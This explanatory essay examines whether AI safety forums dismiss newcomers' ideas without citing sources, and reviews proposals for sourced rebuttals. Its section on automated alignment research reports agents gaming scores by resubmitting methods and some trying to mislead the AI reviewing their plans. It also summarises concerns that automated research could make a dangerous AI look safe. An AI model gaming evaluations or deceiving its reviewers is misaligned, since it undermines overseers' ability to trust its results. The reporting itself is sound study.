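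Moderators tick the "Not addressing relevant prior discussion" box when a post doesn't address or build on earlier discussion that much of the LessWrong audience already knows. The notice doesn't name that discussion, but authors who don't know where to find it can ask in a monthly open thread, use the site's search or look through its page of concepts. On the five-step scale, this is a referral to a whole body of writing, and a larger one than "read the Sequences", because the relevant discussion could be anywhere on the site.

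The same notice covers posts that argue against a position without making clear who holds it, for example because they link to no earlier discussion. A moderator can therefore fault an author for not citing earlier discussion without citing any in the notice.

In the moderators' defence, they are saying that the post's author hasn't engaged with earlier work, not that anybody has refuted the post. The author could fix that omission without changing their mind. A moderator can also see that a post on AI boxing cites nothing without remembering which post it should have cited. But a moderator who knows that relevant discussion exists presumably has at least one example in mind, and could add it to the notice in one line.

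The team responded to suspicions of secret censorship by publishing the posts it rejected. Until then, moderators could either approve weak posts and let users vote them down, which wasted readers' time, or block them out of public view, where nobody would notice a mistake, even though the moderators often disagreed among themselves. Rejected posts now stay off the main site, but anyone can read them in the moderation log, usually with the reason for rejection. People who disagree can message the team, raise the case in an open thread or write a post about it. The team promised to listen to objections, but not to change its decisions. It also thought newcomers should be less afraid to post, because the worst result was now some feedback from a moderator instead of downvotes from many users.

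One reader who opened the log wrote that it hurt their eyes and increased their respect for the moderators. They found a post in Chinese, a video addressed to Yudkowsky and somebody who heard voices at night. They also found mediocre fiction about AI and many introductory questions, which they thought would be fine once a month but not every day. A moderator admitted that fiction from new users was too hard to evaluate, but a colleague was more willing to accept it.

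That reader's account supports the moderators, although it is one person's impression and the strangest posts are the easiest to remember. Another exchange suggests that moderators weren't simply rejecting unwelcome conclusions. When a commenter objected to an offensive submission about a social taboo, a moderator said they hoped LessWrong could discuss the morality of such taboos and that they might have approved a better argument.

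### Membership of the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 to give leading researchers a place to talk and to bring new researchers into the field. A small membership makes the first aim easier but the second harder.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a LessWrong post, came from a researcher who had applied three times and had reached the team only through a personal contact. They had co-written a post that appeared on the forum but couldn't answer comments on it there. They expected that the forum was excluding people who would contribute usefully. They also worried that the many AI researchers who still considered long-term AI safety a fringe concern might take it even less seriously if they learned that its forum was closed.

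An administrator apologised and promised to fix the trouble with comments, which they said was a bug. The rest was deliberate. The team accepted almost no applications and didn't reply to them, but kept the information for when it next chose people to invite. It thought of members as curators more than authors, since any member could promote a post or comment from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. Almost all the researchers it consulted before the launch had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because the discussion on such forums was so poor. Outsiders could still post on LessWrong, where members or moderators would usually promote a good, relevant comment within a day. The administrator thought this was a much lower barrier than getting into a journal.

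The researcher had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum. They warned against giving the impression of an "old boys' club" and asked for acceptance rates or examples of a sufficient track record. They also suggested trial memberships. The administrator replied that people would feel disappointed or angry when a trial ended, and that explaining every promotion decision would take two or three full-time staff. But authors still waiting after a day could ask through the site's chat button and get a straight answer within 24 hours. The researcher, who had never realised the button was for chat, was pleased with this.

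The researcher also asked whether their own record was good enough. The administrator said it wasn't, unless they added some highly relevant papers or really great references, but conceded that the team might have "a particular blindspot around transparency work", meaning research into how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The researcher had co-written a review of such work. The administrator had recently come to think transparency work was more important, and could imagine later feeling "really silly" about the decision.

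This is the most useful evidence in the dispute because it shows how people can keep out good work without disliking its conclusions. To invite people who do good alignment research, the team needs a view about which research is good, so even an honest quality standard includes some doctrine. The administrator did volunteer the weakness, though, and the researcher learned where they stood.

The standard for membership remains high. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that prospective members must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. It also describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the transparency research that the administrator had worried about undervaluing.

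### Shah's account of the audience

Researchers can feel out of place on a forum even when it welcomes them. In 2019 Rohin Shah wrote on LessWrong that he was discouraged from taking part because the audience there and on the Alignment Forum mostly worked from assumptions he didn't share. He first called these assumptions "the MIRI viewpoint", then switched to "viewpoint X" because he hadn't defined them precisely. He associated the viewpoint with a focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what a system is trying to achieve. He also associated it with emphasising precision over robustness to errors, and with wanting every idea to connect through logical steps to a full solution.

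Shah had some evidence. In his series of posts on how machines might learn human values, the third chapter contained the view he wanted to get across, and he wrote the first two partly to help people with viewpoint X understand why anyone would hold it. Readers gave the third chapter fewer upvotes than the first two. He also looked at about twenty recent Alignment Forum posts and classified all of them, except newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from viewpoint X.

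Nobody had told Shah his ideas were old, and he didn't describe hostility. The lack of people near his own position put him off more than the assumptions did. But his account helps explain how an "already considered" dismissal can be sincere and still fail to address the newcomer's idea. A regular's reasons for thinking boxing fails may hold only for extremely superintelligent systems, while the newcomer has a much weaker system in mind.

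Shah also described moving a public discussion with another researcher to private messages. He estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have through long comments, mainly because they could reply immediately, but also because he didn't have to justify his statements to onlookers. He later posted a summary, but doubted that he would understand the original messages in two months. Newcomers could not follow the argument as it happened, even though neither researcher was trying to exclude them.

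The person questioning Shah urged him to keep posting and noted that many MIRI researchers had apparently backed away from demanding a path to a full solution. Shah agreed that their writing reflected this, but didn't know whether their votes did.

### Insularity

More recently, people on Shah's side have become the mainstream of AI safety, and some of the older community feel outnumbered. John Wentworth, whose account of newcomers' first ideas helps explain the regulars' impatience, wrote a post arguing that almost all alignment research was worthless. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise one of the few conferences Wentworth praised, objected to these "blanket dismissals". He listed work he considered valuable, including research on AI systems that debate each other under human supervision, and worried that contempt for mainstream ideas was hardening in parts of the rationalist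 community.

One commenter pointed out that Wentworth was taking the low quality of the research as background, not trying to convince people who disagreed, so he may have had an argument that he didn't give in that post. That is true, but an unsourced dismissal is very hard to answer when the argument behind it may exist without being stated.

Another commenter asked Oldenziel what someone should do after identifying several "defeaters", problems that will make any alignment attempt fail unless it addresses them, and finding other researchers who partly agree. The commenter described explaining these problems to "tens or hundreds of newcomers", who apparently never managed to avoid them, and asked whether the advice was just to be less snooty.

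Oldenziel asked the commenter why they were so confident, saying that people in the criticised fields understood the problem very well and that many were thinking hard about it. "I don't believe you," the commenter replied. The commenter was more confident that most people in the field didn't understand the defeaters than about any one defeater, and based this on talking to many researchers there and on the work those researchers chose to do.

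Researchers who understood and rejected an objection said to defeat their approach would choose the same research as those who hadn't understood it. If a newcomer's continued disagreement counts as proof that they haven't understood, no further argument they make can show that they have.

The commenter did explain one objection in enough detail for outsiders to judge it for themselves. They argued that studying a mind through the activity of its neurons is like trying to learn arithmetic by examining a calculator's transistors. Another participant answered that an AI that understood this lower level better than people do could exploit it in ways they wouldn't expect. The commenter replied that people couldn't stop such an AI anyway, and would do better to learn how to build one that didn't want to take control.

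Some people inside the field also think it is too closed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews based on a standard list of questions, includes insularity among the mistakes that participants attributed to the AI safety movement. Nine participants worried that the movement relied too heavily on certain kinds of theoretical argument. A reader on LessWrong agreed about the insularity but asked how far anyone could avoid it. The reader had tried to write a realistic story about a world with human-level AI, posted a draft before noticing the site's special rules, and failed to get it approved.

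Critics also accuse the community of ignoring outside literature while expecting outsiders to know its own. One outsider, after about a year of posting on LessWrong, complained of "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields". Their example was a set of posts on "semiotic physics", which as far as they could tell applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as though nobody had thought of it before. They admitted they couldn't do the mathematics themselves. But Transformer reports a similar complaint from specialists in natural language processing, the older academic field concerned with computers and language. These specialists found that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability didn't engage with academic venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods.

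LessWrong's rejection notice makes the charge of gatekeeping harder to dismiss. In it, moderators recommend linking to existing LessWrong posts as "a great way" to show familiarity with earlier discussion. A well-read author who cites only journal articles could therefore still be judged unfamiliar with that discussion.

Some members have wanted people to read beyond the sequences. In an older thread, a self-described defender of "read the sequences" also urged people to read the books Yudkowsky mentions, and complained that the site had too little mathematics. Another member suggested compiling everything Yudkowsky had recommended, so that people could also ask newcomers to read "actual books and articles".

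People usually defend working within a small network by saying it is faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. That delay is a good reason to publish without waiting for a journal, but it doesn't excuse ignoring papers that journals have already published, since reading an old paper takes no longer than reading an old forum post.

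Academics have been dismissive too. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them wrote off alignment as "very fringe". He had earlier written on LessWrong that some established researchers thought its members were extremely confident and knew very little. When he asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. If both sides think like this, each can keep believing the other has nothing useful to say.

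An EA Forum writer thought secrecy at MIRI made people afraid to suggest strange ideas, because they imagined that MIRI had tried something similar, failed and never written it up. This is another kind of exclusion, in which newcomers apply the "already considered" dismissal to their own ideas. The writer also asked how anybody was supposed to become good enough for the few places available. A commenter answered that competent people with no experience could get money to learn far more easily than the writer supposed, and called this a strength of the field. The writer was delighted and said they were working towards conceding the point completely.

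### The First Monday study

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to describe this community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how social, intellectual and organisational practices create the community and hold it together, looking at four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

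Ahmed and colleagues argue that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Their opening example is an invented student who finds the community's forums while looking for like-minded people and chooses a career because of what they read there. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety papers from the same forums in their spare time.

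*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, cites the study as a warning that close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation could produce a monoculture. A regular who says "it doesn't work" without giving reasons is also relying on reputation.

The study doesn't establish that the forums turn away good criticism, because it examines how the community forms and spreads its ideas, not what happens to individual challengers. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their work can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the study appeared in a special issue in which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf's introduction criticized gatekeeping in mainstream computer science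 as well. They wrote that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seemed to limit what could appear in the field's publications.

When somebody shared the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader found them hard to read and couldn't identify the main point. The poster explained that it wasn't their paper and apologised for the confusion. Someone also suggested changing the formatting. Everyone was polite, but nobody discussed whether the study was right. That resembles the complaint from 2012, although the thread was very short and the reader may have been right about the prose.

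### Separating quality control from doctrine

One way to tell quality control from protection of doctrine is to reverse a post's conclusion and ask whether moderators would treat it the same way. Suppose two newcomers write equally careful posts about boxing, and neither cites anything. The first concludes that boxing will fail, the second that it will work. If moderators reject both for ignoring earlier discussion, they are enforcing a standard, even if it's a harsh one. If they reject only the second, they are protecting a belief, perhaps without realising it, because a post they agree with doesn't seem to leave any objections unanswered.

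The popularity of some dissenting posts doesn't settle whether these dismissals amount to gatekeeping. One defender of LessWrong pointed to a highly upvoted post that offered a bet against people who expected advanced AI soon. But the site's members particularly like bets as a form of argument, so the post's success is little evidence of how they would treat an equally good critic who didn't know the local conventions.

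The public record of rejected posts would allow a better test. Researchers could take first posts about AI from that record, add approved first posts from the same months, and remove the authors' names and the moderators' decisions. Raters could then score how clear and well argued each post was, while other people recorded whether it agreed with the site's usual views. Some raters should come from outside the site, since insiders may find familiar conclusions better argued. Raters also shouldn't give credit for citing LessWrong, because that is part of the standard being tested.

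Suppose the raters found 100 sceptical posts and 100 agreeing ones of equal quality, and moderators had rejected 60 of the sceptical posts but 30 of the agreeing ones. That would be strong evidence of a double standard. Similar rejection rates would be strong evidence against one, even if sceptics wrote most of the rejected posts, since sceptical newcomers may write more of the weak posts.

Researchers could also look for the earlier discussion behind each "Not addressing relevant prior discussion" notice. If they usually found one that covered the author's version of the idea, the notices would be unhelpful but accurate. If they often found nothing, or only a discussion of a different version, moderators would be rejecting people for failing to answer arguments that may not exist.

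The log covers only new users' submissions, so it wouldn't show how regulars reply to people who are already on the site. Researchers would also have to exclude the many recent posts that language models wrote. The log doesn't cover applications to the Alignment Forum either, and the researcher who applied there three times learned the reasons only by writing a public post about it.

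## How does a wrong dismissal come to light?

If a regular rejects an idea for a mistaken reason, other people can find the mistake only if they can see the reason. If the newcomer with the proof checker reads that a confined AI would persuade its keepers to release it, they can object that their AI outputs only proofs, and a third person can ask whether a proof could carry a hidden message. That discussion can't start if the regular says only "It doesn't work." If the regular has also forgotten the argument, nobody in the conversation can check it.

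Arguments also go out of date, so one that was sound for the systems people imagined in 2010 may fail for later ones. If a dismissal gives only the verdict, people can't tell from it how old the argument is.

### When the old objection is the mistake

In a long argument in the comments under johnswentworth's 2022 post on newcomers' first ideas, Radford Neal took Wentworth to be proposing a kind of screening. A newcomer suggests A, and somebody more experienced explains why it won't work. The same happens with B, and so on until the newcomer reaches some Q that nobody has thought of. Neal pointed out that the field might not need a Q, because the missing discovery might be a flaw in the reason for rejecting B. Newcomers used to having a mentor rule ideas out would be unlikely to look for that flaw. Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal, and to keep trying to make B work, after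 reading the dismissal in a paper than after hearing it from a mentor.

Neal's imaginary mentor at least gives reasons, which is more than an unsourced dismissal does.

Wentworth replied that he wasn't proposing this. He thought people should practise finding flaws with their peers, not with someone whose judgment they would hesitate to question. Another commenter, GeneSmith, then raised a similar worry that once researchers have heard a plausible explanation for something that doesn't fit, they are less likely to discover that the explanation is wrong. If training programmes became the fast track into the field, the most talented students would all hear the same explanations. Wentworth thought he had already dealt with this objection, and he handled it well by pointing GeneSmith, in one sentence, to his reply to Neal and asking whether it had missed anything. GeneSmith said it pretty much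 covered the point.

Jan Kulveit was concerned that training a mental model of Yudkowsky had led people to think in a crude version of his terms. This concern is harder to answer, because people who absorb a framework tend to notice the flaws it makes visible and miss the rest. Wentworth said he had deliberately kept the imagined adviser separate from his students' own views. Several times he had disagreed with a student, who replied that their mental model of him had already made the same objection. They could evidently predict his view without sharing it. He conceded that this wasn't quite direct evidence that they were still thinking in their own terms. People can reject a conclusion and still accept the terms used to reach it.

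### Ideas that might have worked

The commenter moridinamael worried that people reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only those that are guaranteed to fail. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work, in which case the field would be left with half-developed ideas, each abandoned when somebody thought of a way it could go wrong.

Wentworth answered that critics who name one failure are often making a broader point. Suppose a regular objects that the newcomer's proof checker might contain a bug, and the newcomer replies that a bug is unlikely in such a short program. The regular may have meant the bug as one example of a surprise that would ruin the plan, like faulty hardware or a badly worded mathematical statement. Wentworth argued that surprises are certain in a new field, so a plan that fails at the first one will fail in practice, and ruling out a bug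 does little to help it.

This is a good reason to reject a fragile plan, but it works only if the regular explains it. Otherwise the newcomer will fix the one bug they heard about and won't know to ask whether a single surprise really would ruin the plan.

Quintin Pope, another commenter, thought the community's reasons for dismissing ideas were often wrong, because people reason badly without experiments. His example was training an AI by rewarding it whenever it makes you smile. He called this a terrible idea that would probably fail, but he didn't think anybody had clearly explained the mechanism that would guarantee its failure.

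Wentworth answered by advising people to drop unlikely ideas without waiting for proof and leave them to one or two others. This is a reasonable way to plan a working week, even if some of the dismissals are wrong. But it relies on those one or two people to catch the errors, so they need to know the reason they are testing and that the question is still open. Being told "people considered this and it doesn't work" discourages them from checking.

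### How many readers does it take?

A wrong dismissal is more likely to come to light if newcomers can read the argument behind it. Suppose an argument against some idea contains a flaw, and each newcomer who reads it has a 20% chance of spotting the flaw. If ten newcomers read it independently, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 89%. If nobody shows them the argument, that chance is zero, however many times regulars repeat the dismissal.

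The table adds some less tidy cases. All the inputs are invented.

| What happens to the ten newcomers | Average chance that each one exposes the flaw | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| They all read the argument | 20% | 89% |
| They all read it, but only a quarter of those who spot the flaw say so | 5% | 40% |
| They all read it, but there is a 50% chance that they share a blind spot | 20% | 50% |
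| Regulars refer them to a whole body of writing, and one in ten finds the argument | 2% | 18% |
| They get a bare assertion | 0% | 0% |

The second row reflects the silence that some newcomers described, since a flaw that a reader notices privately helps nobody else.

In the blind-spot row, half the time the newcomers all share an assumption that hides the flaw. The other half of the time, each newcomer has a 40% chance of seeing it. Each newcomer's average chance is still 20%, but adding readers soon stops helping because the chance that at least one of them sees the flaw can't exceed 50%. This row may be the most realistic, since Wentworth complained that newcomers start with the same few ideas, and they may well have the same few oversights.

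The senior scientist who asked for places at alignment workshops argued that insiders get stuck in the early phase of any field because their concepts, tools and analogies are too similar. Outsiders don't share the experts' false beliefs, though they also don't know the much larger number of things that experts have right. If so, one reader from another discipline may be worth more than the next ten from machine learning, even though that reader will probably need more explained.

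The calculation leaves out false alarms. Of ten newcomers who read the argument, two on average spot the real flaw. If five others wrongly think they have found one, the regulars get five bad objections along with the two good ones. If the argument is sound, every objection is bad. Bad objections are a real burden on the regulars, who already feel they have answered enough newcomers.

The zero in the last row is also slightly too low, because a newcomer may work out the missing argument alone or try the idea despite the dismissal.

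### What happened to using AI to align AI

Many people have tried the most common of Wentworth's "Bad Ideas", training an AI to help align AI. A leading AI company had announced this as its plan sixteen days before he published his list in September 2022.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a plan to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. The plan relied on the belief that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. There was some early evidence that assistance helps, since people found 50% more flaws in a set of summaries when a model supplied critical comments. The paper also acknowledges that the assistant's own biases might distort the reviews, and that the weakest model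 capable of helping might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first.

Wentworth's main objection concerns that same belief. He set it out six months after his list, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). He began with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth thought that people who handed alignment over to an AI would be like this client. They couldn't tell good research from research that merely looked good, so they couldn't train an AI to produce the good kind. Worse, they wouldn't realise that anything had gone wrong, so they couldn't fix it by trying again. He advised learning more about the hard parts of alignment first, since even partial understanding would make people better clients.

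One reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* thought it neglected the main source of hope, that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argued that if this were mostly false, even someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. But the reviewer agreed that a reckless company might follow its own AI's overconfident advice, and expected outsourcing to help only if people moved slowly and had safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build. This left a fairly specific disagreement about how well people can recognise good alignment research, and under what conditions. Dismissing the idea with "people considered that years ago" would not have revealed that disagreement.

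In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made the idea the centre of a four-year programme with 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike, who co-led the new team, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team would then ask this system to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI also invited applications from machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, so a newcomer whose idea a regular had dismissed the year before could now apply to work on it.

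By 2026, Anthropic had given nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of finding better ways for weak AI models to supervise the training of stronger ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, followed in August. It used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed methods, tested them and shared their findings. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's starting performance and a perfect result. These shares were averaged so that failing to improve on any one benchmark made the total zero.

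The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours. Their best methods also worked on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while methods from six researchers averaged 20%.

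That comparison makes the agents look better than it should. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, which is why Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct. They also acknowledge that the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, so some of the difference is luck. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. The count includes only the cheating that another AI recognised.

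The experiment closest to the original idea had a weaker model help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

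### What the critics still say

None of this refutes the original objections. A company can devote a fifth of its computing power to an idea that fails. The August experiments did not test the situation that worried Wentworth, because people had chosen benchmarks that could show whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research, where a client would be most likely to accept bad work.

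The results do count against a blanket claim that "it doesn't work". A newcomer who had proposed using AI to reduce measurable kinds of bad behaviour would have had a useful idea. If a regular had dismissed that idea in 2022 without giving a reason, neither of them could now say whether the results had proved the regular wrong, because nobody would know what the objection was. Wentworth's written argument can still be tested by finding alignment work that people can't score with a benchmark and checking whether they can tell when an AI has done it badly.

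*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute three months before the August study, is the fullest recent statement of the critics' case. It argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI involved is trying to deceive them. For instance, somebody has to judge how much a model's behaviour in tests reveals about what it will do once people rely on it. There is no clear standard for a correct answer, and human judgment may be wrong in consistent ways. Training an AI to win human approval would then leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Some might also be mistakes no person would make, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals to the model that it is a test.

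Bowkis and colleagues also worry about shared blind spots. Ten papers might each conclude that the next AI is safe, but if they all rely on the same unproven assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. Copies of one AI have the same training, so they are likely to make the same errors. The August agents did tend to converge, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. Exploring more widely wasn't associated with better scores, so converging didn't obviously hurt them, but in that work the benchmarks could expose a bad method.

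Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on the same process, because people might release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers that the case for its safety was wrong. Wentworth made much the same point about iteration three years earlier.

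They treat the idea as a set of unsolved research problems, much as Hubinger did in 2022, and don't conclude that people should abandon it. They suggest ways to measure how serious the difficulty is. One is to give AI agents the notes and code from a finished research project whose results came out too late to be in their training data. The agents would continue the project, and people who already knew how it ended could check their work.

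## What rules have been proposed for naming the source, and do they work?

Most of the proposed rules would lead newcomers to the argument itself and differ mainly in who has to find it or write it down.

In April 2023 a commenter on *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* wanted moderators to link newcomers who repeat an argument the site has already discussed at length to the discussion of that specific argument. The commenter's examples of such arguments were that computers can't do harm because people can unplug them, and that general intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems (mathematical results showing that no learning method does best on every possible problem). The commenter also wanted moderators to make clear that newcomers were welcome to challenge the community's basic assumptions.

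Under this rule the person who replies does the work, which is easy if they know where the rebuttal is. They also have to decide which kind of newcomer they are dealing with. The plan with the proof checker, for example, looks like the old boxing idea, but it also challenges the assumption that a useful AI has to communicate with people.

The commenter also objected to telling authors that they had failed to acknowledge existing discussion, because somebody with a new and good argument shouldn't need to acknowledge it. The commenter preferred a notice saying that LessWrong had already addressed the author's argument extensively. A moderator asked how anyone could know their argument was new without knowing the standard ones. To the moderator, it seemed fair to want some sign that people knew the basics if a few dozen of them turned up every day asking "why not just X?"

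The moderator's version is easier to apply because a missing citation is easy to spot. The commenter's version is a stronger claim, so a moderator who used it honestly would need a particular rebuttal in mind and could link to it. The rejection notice LessWrong adopted is closer to the moderator's version.

### Writing the answer once

A link only helps if somebody has written a rebuttal that people can link to. In the same month, one moderator tried to provide such rebuttals by drafting replies to common kinds of AI post. One reply is for people who want to instruct an AI to do some specific helpful thing. It explains that nobody knows how to point an AI at any chosen goal, and that a simple English instruction hides many assumptions.

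The moderator told newcomers who thought AI risk was absurd that there are several separate arguments for expecting a catastrophe, so refuting one wouldn't settle the matter. But the moderator would be "fairly excited" to see somebody disprove a claim in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* or find a way around it. That gave sceptics specific claims to challenge, which is more useful than being told that their objection is old.

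The moderator does nearly all the work here, but only once per idea. The drafts were weakest where the answers were hard to write. The entry on posts arguing that alignment is doomed called them poorly argued without discussing their arguments. For posts about quantum immortality (the idea that nobody experiences their own death because some version of them always survives), the moderator regretted having no short primer that readers could follow without a lot of other philosophy.

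John Wentworth's series *Why Not Just...* does the same job at essay length. Its title is the newcomer's usual question, and each essay gives one experienced researcher's objections to a common proposal. Wentworth was the right person to write the objections down because he already knew them, but writing them took time. A newcomer who heard his objection to outsourcing alignment research in the six months before his essay on it came out couldn't have read his full argument.

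### Somewhere to ask, and somewhere to look

Ruby, a member of the LessWrong team, suggested two ways to spread the work of answering basic questions more widely. Introductory threads leave it to whoever feels like doing it. A "101 Friendly" tag would let authors mark posts where commenters needn't know the standard arguments, and the software could restrict some new users to commenting on those posts. Both ideas spare regulars who don't want to repeat themselves, but neither ensures that a newcomer gets a source, because volunteers in an introductory thread can also write "people considered this years ago" without citing one.

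Ruby's third idea, an "Argument Wiki", addresses the missing source more directly. It would collect the arguments for and against contested claims, such as the "sharp left turn" (the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow whatever had kept it aligned). It could also answer elementary questions, such as whether a very smart AI would realise that it shouldn't be evil. A question-and-answer site called Stampy already did some of this, but it took one-sentence questions and tried to match them to existing ones. Users had to go through about three layers before they could propose their own. Ruby thought newcomers needed room to explain an idea properly.

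A wiki would record both sides, so a newcomer could see whether anybody had answered the rebuttal. But somebody would have to keep it current. An entry written in 2022 on using AI to align AI would have needed rewriting several times by 2026.

In a later discussion about merging duplicate conversations, two LessWrong users considered giving much of this work to software. One disliked the advice to consult chatbots and commission AI research reports before writing anything. When this user researched an idea first, they often lost interest before expressing it. They also worried that reading would overwrite whatever was unusual in their original view, and that nobody would be able to see that they had been thinking about the subject.

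They wanted newcomers to write first. Language-model bots would then suggest where the post belonged in a map of existing conversations, and people could support or oppose each suggested link. If the post added nothing new, it would count towards an existing entry. Users would earn karma for finding links that searches miss, since people often describe the same idea in different words. The other user doubted the value of showing that you had thought about a question without reading what others had written on it. They also insisted on automating most of the system, because people with deep knowledge have little time to read other people's posts, let alone catalogue them.

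One advantage of this plan is that a newcomer could dispute a bad match. If a bot linked the proof checker post to one about talking machines because both mentioned "boxing", the newcomer could object to the link and explain the difference, though someone would still have to read the explanation.

Another proposal, from an author whose post the moderators had rejected, was for the field to use "structured rebuttals instead of silent rejections". The author argued that missing a real alignment insight could be catastrophic, while time spent on a few dead ends is a trivial loss. By the author's paraphrase, the moderators had said that the post might be fine, but that speculative theories took too long to evaluate and most similar ones had been wrong. They had also said they might reconsider if the author took part more widely. They hadn't claimed that anybody had refuted the theory, and the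 author called their reply respectful and transparent.

That argument works when there are only a few dead ends. In 2025, 8 to 20 chatbot discoveries arrived each day, and a half-hour rebuttal for each would take four to ten hours a day. The same author's quicker suggestion was to label posts as polished theories or early explorations. The person submitting the post could do that in a few seconds, and readers would know what standard to apply.

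### Rules for peer reviewers

Nobody seems to have tested any of these proposals on an alignment forum. Academic peer review is a useful comparison because reviewers often reject papers for lack of novelty, and some conferences have rules about how they do it.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, expects reviewers who call a work "not novel" to provide references. Since October 2024, it has let authors report reviews that don't, along with other common faults. Area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, judge whether each report has merit and take it into account when they summarise the reviews. LessWrong has moderators but no similar way to report an unsourced dismissal.

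ACL sets duties for authors too. They should in principle cite all relevant earlier work, however it was presented, and compare their own work with it. They must also credit work that influenced them. The general rule has two qualifications, but it is much like what LessWrong asks of newcomers in its rejection notice.

ACL has also tried to change reviewers' incentives. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* lists extremely terse reviews, missed deadlines and unprofessional language as examples of misconduct. Excellent reviewers may win free online attendance at a conference. Since April 2024, at least one author of each submission has had to volunteer as a reviewer, so people who add to the reviewing workload also help with it. A forum couldn't ask the same of most newcomers, because they don't yet know the standard arguments.

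A smaller rule would be easier to copy. For its 2023 conference, ACL told reviewers to reread their first draft and look for "weaknesses" that were really suggestions. A regular participant could likewise reread a reply before posting it and check whether it gives a reason or only a verdict.

There is some evidence that this kind of prompting helps. *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) labels sentences from real reviews by type of "lazy thinking", meaning quick rules of thumb that reviewers use in place of proper assessment. Training language models on the labelled sentences made them 10 to 20 points better at detecting lazy thinking. In a controlled experiment, reviews that people revised with feedback about lazy thinking were more comprehensive and easier to act on than reviews written without it.

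The experiment covered lazy thinking in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a reference. A more useful review also doesn't necessarily lead to a fairer decision. Still, a forum could try similar software that displays "Where?" when a regular types "people considered this years ago". LessWrong already runs an AI-text detector on posts, so adding this automatic check wouldn't be a big change.

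Reviewers have agreed to assess a paper, and a chair can hold them to it, but forum regulars have made no such commitment. A fair forum rule would therefore apply only to people who choose to say that somebody has refuted an idea, and would let everyone else scroll past.

### Bad links

A reply that cites a source can still mislead, most simply by linking to the wrong argument. This is an easy mistake to make when two proposals share a name. Requiring the person replying to write one sentence on why the old argument applies would usually expose it.

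A link can also lead to something far too long. The moderators preparing for the rush of new users in 2023 had a good remedy for long posts. They asked first-time authors to state their main point in about three sentences and, if possible, to mention the strongest evidence for it. A regular who links to a 10,000-word essay could summarize it for the newcomer in the same way.

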